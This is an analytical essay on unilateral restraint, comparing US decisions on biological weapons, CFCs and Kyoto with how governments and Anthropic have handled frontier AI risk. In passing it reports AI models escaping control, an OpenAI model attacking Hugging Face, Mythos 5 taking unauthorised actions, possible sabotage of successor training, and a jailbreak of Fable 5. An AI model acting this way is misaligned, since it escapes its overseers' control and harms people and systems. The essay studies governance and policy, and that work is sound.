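Complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, would by contrast have cost the United States $325 billion in 1990 dollars, according to estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Sunstein uses. The country would have gained $12 billion in benefits if every party complied, and roughly nothing if it complied alone. Other economists expected much more damage from climate change, and Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein's article in 2008, objected that cost-benefit analysis was an unreliable guide. But the Senate evidently expected a bad bargain. It voted 95–0 against any agreement that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

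### Renouncing biological weapons

In 1969 the United States had stocks of anthrax and other agents for infecting people, animals and crops. As criticism of these weapons grew during the Vietnam War, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review.

National Security Council staff summarised the findings that October. Lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They were unreliable, and nobody could be sure of confining the disease to the target. Retaliation would take too long, because a country would first have to recognise that it was under attack, and the agents would then need time to infect the enemy. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. Biological weapons were also cheap, and almost any industrial country could produce them. A country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to gain if poorer countries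 acquired another means of mass killing.

Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full biological arsenal. On 25 November President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological warfare, restrict its research to defence and dispose of its stocks, according to the text in the Meselson Archive.

Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which set out the decisions, the United States would keep them for deterrence and retaliation. It had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and its officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons in Europe. They also thought that retaliating in kind could be militarily useful, because it would force Soviet troops to fight in masks and protective clothing too. So Nixon renounced only the first use of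 chemical weapons.

In 1972 the United States joined more than 100 other countries in signing the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it while already violating it. Some time between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet Union had decided to build a much larger programme, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to look for deadlier germs. Nearly 50 scientific institutes and factories took part, along with five military facilities, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The programme continued until President Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992.

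### Whether the renunciation lowered the risk

The United States lost very little by its restraint. Its nuclear weapons still gave the Soviet Union reason not to attack. A stock of American anthrax would not have protected anyone from a Soviet epidemic, because protection depends on early warning, vaccines and treatment. Nixon had kept defensive research.

The effect on the total risk is harder to judge. Closing the American programme removed the chance that its weapons would escape, fall into the wrong hands or start an epidemic in a war. Meanwhile the Soviet programme became more dangerous, and in 1979 it released anthrax over the city of Sverdlovsk in the deadliest known accident of its kind during the Cold War. But the Soviet expansion should count against American restraint only to the extent that the restraint caused it.

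For illustration, suppose the American and Soviet programmes each began with a 1% chance of causing a terrible epidemic, and the American chance then fell to zero while the Soviet chance rose to 4%. The total risk would have risen from about 2% to 4%. Even so, the total would have been lower than without the American decision, unless that decision caused about a third or more of the Soviet increase.

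The evidence suggests that it was responsible for less than that. Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling behind and saw military work as the way to get money for it. Ovchinnikov supposedly remarked that the party leadership would not fund ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The KGB, the security service, also told Soviet scientists in briefings that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that this false belief led the Soviet Union to produce more anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

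The United States had encouraged this mistaken belief with a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". The CIA also kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order, as Wampler (2001) notes in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. Soviet leaders who believed the American programme was continuing were not taking advantage of American restraint. A real American programme would have given them at least as much reason to expand their own.

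Some Soviet officials probably knew that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence had good evidence of this, and they may have seen a chance to get ahead. American openness also seems to have helped the Soviet programme. The United States declassified many documents from its old programme in the 1970s, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design. However, Soviet officers who considered biological weapons pointless may have found support in Nixon's decision.

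The renunciation probably lowered the total risk, although Soviet records remain secret and the scientists who have talked were not senior enough to know why Soviet leaders acted. It clearly failed to reassure the Soviet Union, even though foreign journalists watched the Americans destroy their weapons. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were being converted into a cancer research centre, and he complained that the visit was superficial.

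### What the United States would and wouldn't give up

The decisions about ozone, climate and weapons follow a pattern.

| What the United States could give up | Its value at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs in spray cans | Low, with cheap substitutes | Banned them alone |
| Other uses of CFCs | $21 billion | Cut them under a treaty |
| Greenhouse gas emissions under Kyoto | $325 billion | Rejected the treaty |
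| Biological weapons | No clear military use | Renounced them alone |
| Chemical weapons | Useful for deterrence and retaliation | Kept them |

The United States held back alone when what it gave up was worth little to it. Olson's condition, that a country will supply a public good alone if its own benefit exceeds the total cost, does not explain this pattern by itself. By the EPA's estimate, making the deeper CFC cuts alone would have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost, yet it put its effort into getting other countries to make them too.

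American officials wrote their low assessment of biological weapons before Nixon decided to give them up, so they were not playing down something the country had already renounced. The Soviet Union is a more serious problem for this pattern, because it also had nuclear weapons but reached the opposite conclusion about biological ones. Restraint therefore depends on how much a government thinks something is worth, and a persuasive scientist can change that. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former colleague, studies showing that biological weapons were risky and of limited use. Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders of the opposite.

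Nuclear testing provides a counterexample. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, but the Soviet Union extended its moratorium several times before resuming tests in February 1987. So a great power can give up something its armed forces value for a year and a half, even when its rival does not. The Soviet Union could do so partly because its existing weapons still worked and a gap in testing did not threaten its ability to retaliate. The moratorium was also conditional, like the pause that Irving proposes for a leading AI company, and it ended after the United States refused to join.

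### Which side of the line frontier AI is on

The United States had a better weapon when it gave up anthrax in 1969 and a cheaper propellant when it gave up CFCs in aerosols in 1978. It has no substitute for frontier AI. The stock market depends heavily on AI, and American officials, rightly or wrongly, value beating China at it far more than Nixon's officials valued biological weapons. The United States is therefore unlikely to give up frontier AI alone, just as with chemical weapons and greenhouse gases.

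The comparison with CFCs is discouraging, even though extinction would be far worse than skin cancer and the benefit of restraint might therefore be much larger. Using the earlier value of $3,400 trillion for American lives, restraint costing $30 trillion would have to lower the risk of extinction by 57 percentage points to have benefits 65 times its cost. Even someone who thinks such restraint would pay for itself should expect the government to look for an agreement first.

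Some narrower kinds of restraint may cost as little as the aerosol ban. For instance, developers could stop building models that reason in a form people can't read, which would cost little if readable models work about as well. If that cost the United States $10 billion, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points to match the 65-to-1 ratio. But developers may not learn how much performance they are giving up until a rival has tried models with unreadable reasoning.

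Restraint can also become easier. American companies began looking seriously for CFC substitutes when public alarm and regulation threatened their existing products, and their progress later made a much broader ban acceptable. Safety research could make restraint easier in AI by finding less dangerous designs that keep most of the benefits. However, the safety of these designs would be harder to check. Chemists could measure whether a new refrigerant destroyed ozone, but nobody yet has a comparable test for whether a highly capable AI system will stay under control.

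## What the United States and China have done about AI risk so far

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American agency responsible for testing advanced AI, has a 2026 budget of about $11 million. That is less than the $14.2 million at which the Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death. The US government has still forced one company to withdraw its best models and has reportedly asked two companies to pause a line of research. Neither the United States nor China has slowed the development of more capable AI. The two governments' spending and sacrifices are some evidence of how large they think their own stakes are.

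### Safety budgets

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The advocacy group ARI (2026) told House appropriators in April that Congress had given CAISI $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work. In June, NIST (2026) put CAISI's budget at $11 million. The think tank IFP puts it at $15 million and considers that too little for the agency's tasks.

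NIST plans to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, although the White House has asked Congress to cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall from $844 million to $729 million. So the administration treats CAISI as a priority, but NIST justifies the increase as a way to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

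Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs much more, close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

| | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million |
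| CAISI, planned for 2027 | $28 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | About $90 million (£66 million) |
| What Obernolte thinks CAISI needs | About $100 million |
| NASA's asteroid telescope, 2026 | $300 million |
| 1% of American GDP, the low end of Jones's recommendation | $310 billion |

Jones's figure is probably too high, but CAISI's budget is about 28,000 times smaller. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September. That is about 2,700 times CAISI's yearly budget.

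Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does on CAISI, though its economy is about one-eighth the size. This fits poorly with Olson's theory, which predicts that the largest member of a group will bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Britain's institute also helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 model before its launch in June, so Americans already benefit from British spending.

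China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which dates from February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes without a large staff of its own, so it has no single budget to compare with CAISI's.

Posner infers a government's estimate of a danger from what it declines to buy, and his method implies a very low estimate here. Raising CAISI's budget to $100 million for a year would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 38 million. If the extra money would remove only a thousandth of the risk, turning it down would make sense only if the government put the risk below about 0.003%. CAISI is not the whole of American safety spending, but even if the total were several times CAISI's budget, the implied estimate would still be far below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

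### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls:

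1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
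4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The reference to unintended hacking is notable because it means the president signed a text about AI systems acting against their makers' wishes. But none of the four layers limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one.

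The accord requires almost nothing of the government, so it is weak evidence that the government values its stake highly. It probably required little change from the companies as well. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies already followed several of the practices, and that existing controls had not stopped an OpenAI model from breaking out to attack Hugging Face. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

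Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, defends self-policing by arguing that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Directors who have read an auditor's warning can't easily tell investors that they knew of no problem. This gives a company a reason to fix faults that might cost its shareholders money, but it doesn't make the company take into account harm to everyone else.

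In early December the signatories agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer promise that board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

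The US Commerce Department also runs voluntary reviews of leading models under an executive order of 2 June. Curi reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all taken part. In September ARI (2026) urged Trump to publish the reviews' rules, which were still confidential. Without the rules, outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would delay a release.

### Where Washington has intervened

The strongest American action came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It had launched Fable 5 three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

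The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It says Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the method uncovering a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and Siddiqui (2026), in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its example. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. The withdrawal was temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

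The directive shows that the US government can take a leading model off the market within hours, without waiting for China or the company's competitors. But officials were apparently worried about people using the model to hack, not about the model escaping control. The directive restricted access but left Anthropic free to train a more capable model. Anthropic also bore the cost. The administration was on poor terms with Anthropic, so it might treat another company differently.

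In the second case, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic in early December to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. This account comes from a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies' models had found weaknesses in methods that protect data. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they didn't announce a pause. The White House said in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

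In both cases the US government sought restraint from American companies while foreign competitors remained free to continue. It did so to protect American computers and secrets from an identifiable and immediate danger. Much of the benefit would go to the United States, so these cases do not show that it would restrain AI unilaterally to provide a public good.

### China's rules

China also restricts its own companies without waiting for the United States. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules mostly concern what the system tells people, including about politics. They don't cover a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the Chinese public, although if an agent escaped control, it could well happen inside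 the laboratory, before release.

The larger danger appears in official guidance as well as in the *Qiushi* article. A national framework for AI safety, which Chinese standards officials revised in September 2025, lists the loss of human control among the risks, but it is not law. Like Washington, Beijing has so far acted alone mainly where it saw a direct threat to its own security.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

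Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That month, analysts warned in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

The meetings have produced little in writing. After the September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

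Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentions it, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). By contrast, the White House's written account of the November 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi recorded their agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

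An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation might prevent Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But a channel doesn't require either country to give up any progress in AI, so agreeing to one doesn't show that either would accept a slowdown.

### Three explanations

Governments that do not slow AI development may think the risk is low or that acting alone is useless, or they may want the gains from leading in AI more than they fear a catastrophe. American conduct gives some support to each explanation.

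Trump dismisses calls for restraint as overblown, and CAISI's small budget is consistent with that view. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents eliminating the Biden administration's AI policies as an achievement, but does not claim to have reduced any risk of catastrophe. Yet the administration has not entirely ruled out the danger. Its task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

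Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't is the clearest statement of the view that acting alone is useless. But this view can't explain the safety budget, since alignment research can lower the risk even if China never pauses. A government that feared extinction and thought restraint useless if it acted alone should also be eager for a joint agreement, as the United States was with CFCs. Instead, Kratsios told a summit in India in February 2026 that the United States rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The talks with Xi suggest that this position has since softened slightly.

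The value of winning the AI race best explains the refusal to slow down. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called winning a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Kupor told Curi that nobody in the administration disagrees with the president that "we need to win". Some officials, including Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, want more oversight, while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that might slow development. The ambition to win doesn't explain why the government spends so little on research, because another $89 million for CAISI would hardly threaten America's lead.

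Neglect may explain the budget better than any of the three. The United States also spent too little on eradicating smallpox and preventing pandemics, though nobody doubted that those dangers were real. So a small safety budget doesn't prove that officials have considered the risk and found it low. Perhaps few of them have considered it at all, and few voters have asked them to.

China's motives are harder to infer because it is behind in AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard has much less reason than a leader to pause alone, so China could take the risk of extinction more seriously than the United States does and still be less willing to pause first.

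Two developments would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the science advisers report a substantial chance of losing control of AI and the president accepts it, a low estimate of the risk can no longer explain a tiny research budget. If China offered a slowdown that inspectors could verify, a government held back only by mistrust should accept, while one that wanted the prize would probably refuse while it was ahead. Spending on inspection tools would be an earlier sign that a government wants an agreement, since the tools are most useful to one that does.

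## What AI companies have at stake and what they have given up alone

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no law required it to and no rival had promised to do the same. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has slowed the development of more capable AI. Olson's condition suggests that governments would be more likely than companies to slow down alone, because a country has much more to lose from a catastrophe than a company does.

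### What shareholders can lose

Limited liability means that shareholders risk only the money they have put into a company. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $3 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose their whole investment, its victims recover at most about $1 trillion, and nobody pays the other $2 trillion. If the company kills everyone, nobody is left to sue it. In both cases, the shareholders' financial loss stops at $1 trillion and doesn't include the deaths of outsiders.

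The next table compares that stake with the value of American lives, calculated earlier, and with the value of everyone's lives. For the world, it uses 8 billion people at a round $1 million each, which is far below the American figure and close to the lower Chinese one.

| | Shareholders of a $1 trillion company | Americans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | $1 trillion | $3,400 trillion | $8,000 trillion |
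| Value of lowering the risk by one percentage point | $10 billion | $34 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Risk reduction that justifies $1 billion of research | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 8 million |
| Risk reduction that justifies a delay costing $50 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

The real gap is probably wider for a delay, since competitors gain some of what the delaying company loses.

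A low ceiling on losses also makes gambling attractive. Suppose a new model would raise the company's value by half, to $1.5 trillion, but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The shareholders have a 90% chance of gaining $500 billion and a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, so on average they gain $350 billion, while humanity loses an average of $800 trillion. The shareholders would gain on average at any risk below one in three.

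Lawsuits can correct part of this. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but doesn't think liability is enough. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The internet takeover Amodei fears might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which a trillion-dollar company could pay for but a small developer could not. Once the damage exceeds what a company is worth, a disaster ten times worse costs its shareholders nothing more. Liability therefore gives a large company good reason to prevent moderate disasters, but little further reason to prevent extinction.

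### The people who own and run the company

Staff and founders would die along with everyone else, but counting their lives adds little to the company's stake. If the company employs 5,000 people and each life is valued at $10 million, their lives are worth $50 billion, or 5% of its market value. Including four relatives for each employee brings the total to $250 billion.

Who makes the decisions matters more. Imagine a founder who controls the company but owns only 2% of it, a stake worth $20 billion. A delay that costs the company $50 billion costs the founder $1 billion, or 5% of that stake. The earlier estimate was that an ordinary American would give up roughly 5% of their income for two decades to avoid a 1% risk of death. A founder who felt the same way should accept the delay if it lowered the risk by about one percentage point, while the delay would serve the shareholders' financial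 interest only if it lowered the risk by five points.

The founder may have other reasons to go on. Leading the company that builds superintelligence would bring power and fame as well as money, and the founder may think a rival would build it less carefully.

Shareholders also face the risk of extinction. Someone with $1,000 of the company's shares would lose $50 from the same delay, and at the usual value of a statistical life should accept that loss if the delay reduced their risk of death by one in 200,000. If all the shareholders voted on the delay with their own survival in mind, they might well approve it. But they mostly express their views by buying and selling shares, and no investor can make the world safer by selling a few. The share price therefore reflects expected profits but not the value shareholders place on staying alive, so managers who try to maximise the price will neglect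 something their shareholders want.

Employees have more influence because they are hard to replace. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the staff statement of July 2026, describes many of them as "terrified of what might happen next". But they asked for a coordinated way to slow down, and most stayed in their jobs.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the most complete example of what a company will do alone, because it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, withdrew that promise, and has since paused anyway.

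Anthropic made the promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would stop developing and releasing models until it could. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy also had an escape clause. At first this covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. The promise was therefore conditional, but many people took it to be binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

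Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy in February and found that the requirements had made the company work harder on safety. It had developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version.

Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, governments had shifted their attention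 to competitiveness. Any company acting alone might be unable to achieve the strictest security, since a study by the research institute RAND had found that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. In it, the company explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add a second reason, which is that a threshold that could trigger a pause gave Anthropic an incentive to deny having reached it.

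The first argument treats restraint as a weakest-effort good, meaning that the level of safety depends on the least careful developer. The argument is therefore weaker if every developer adds a separate risk of an accident. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

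| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps experts make new biological or chemical weapons | Extend existing safeguards to more uses and tell policymakers about the worst threats | Make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |
| AI sabotages the training or testing of its successors | Publish what its systems can do, how it monitors them and how large the risk is | Make a strong argument that such sabotage won't happen |
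| AI does the work of top research teams | Research better security, keep and analyse records of AI development, and assess alignment | Make a strong argument that no state or insider could misuse the model and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

The first list is mostly research, monitoring and disclosure. The second requires a developer to show that its system is safe, and a developer that can't would presumably have to wait. This matches the distinction between safety spending and restraint.

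### When Anthropic would still wait

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic describes two cases in which it would delay. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model able to automate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic would delay until it was at least as safe as they were.

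Both commitments fit the race models, in which a large lead or careful rivals make waiting easier to justify. But neither covers a close race against careless rivals, where the danger is greatest and where Anthropic may well find itself. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when the time comes to use it.

Third, Anthropic commits to making a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

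Williams and Freund, who published their assessment through the research group GovAI, at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that the companies that had copied its policy would weaken theirs. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. But on balance, they preferred that Anthropic be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep, and they valued the new public risk reports.

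They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing very capable models. A competitor's behaviour doesn't make it much harder to require a board vote, so the collective action problem can't explain why Anthropic left such promises out.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company might pause even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) guaranteed the full risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas the earlier rule had promised them to all regular staff.

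Version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated research, which can now be crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR may not have measured quite the same thing, but Anthropic could be close to the point where its own policy recommends the strictest precautions for everybody.

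Anthropic's public safety goals are not binding, but it has met at least one of them early. The company reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters against biological and chemical weapons, ahead of a target date of January 2027. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses.

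### From the policy to the two essays

Anthropic did pause within months of dropping the promise, although Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that it ever would. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

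In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Anthropic took the first alone by giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, with roughly the access that employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. The evaluators now include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic could not take the other two steps alone because they required coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments.

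Amodei compared Anthropic's evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators can't fine Anthropic, but they can make it harder for the company to break its word unnoticed, which would make a conditional pause more credible to rivals.

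The second essay, published on 30 November, went further. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei suggested that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. The wait is meant to stop each generation of AI from immediately speeding up work on the next.

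Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. It had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and had limited its own use of one model while it continued testing. More than 100 technical employees are moving from the teams that build models to alignment, security and monitoring, and dozens moved earlier.

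Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continues, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects it to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

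Lifland estimated how much time the measures would gain, using a model of how AI speeds up AI research.

| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, in force from January 2027 | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

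The last figure is very low, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It implies that continued research would recover about 95% of the six weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's footnote. Amodei may be thinking of when the next model will be ready, while Lifland estimates when AI will become dangerous. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the wait matters more than the delay that made the headlines. They also do not account for what Anthropic does with the time. Better security in January could reduce the risk even if dangerous AI arrived only three days later.

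### Is this undersupply?

Anthropic's 14-day wait appears to fit the undersupply that Olson expected from a lone supplier. Amodei thinks everyone should wait at least four times as long. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six model generations would add up to only 84 days, and criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless rivals do too.

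If a 75-day wait is best for everyone, Anthropic's 14 days are 19% of the optimum. In the earlier square-root example, a lone supplier provides a fraction of the optimum equal to the square of its share of the benefit, so a company would need about 43% of the world's benefit to supply that much. The shareholders of a trillion-dollar company receive about one part in 8,000. The example is only an illustration, but no plausible curve would make 14 days a natural choice for a company with so small a share. Either the people who run Anthropic care about more than its shareholders' money, or the company gains something else by waiting.

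The gap between 14 days and 75 doesn't prove selfishness either. A company that cared equally about every human life might still choose a shorter wait for itself alone than for everyone together, because waiting alone removes less risk and may put a less careful rival ahead. Measures that work whatever rivals do are a better test of selfishness. Anthropic's failure to promise a minimum number of safety staff therefore looks more like undersupply of safety than its short waiting period does.

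Companies do some of this safety work partly because it benefits them enough to justify the expense. Anthropic delayed the training mainly to improve alignment and to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them would have the company's most valuable product. Anthropic also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders benefit when a dangerous model is harder to steal, but Anthropic would have reason to pay for much of this work even if it didn't care about them.

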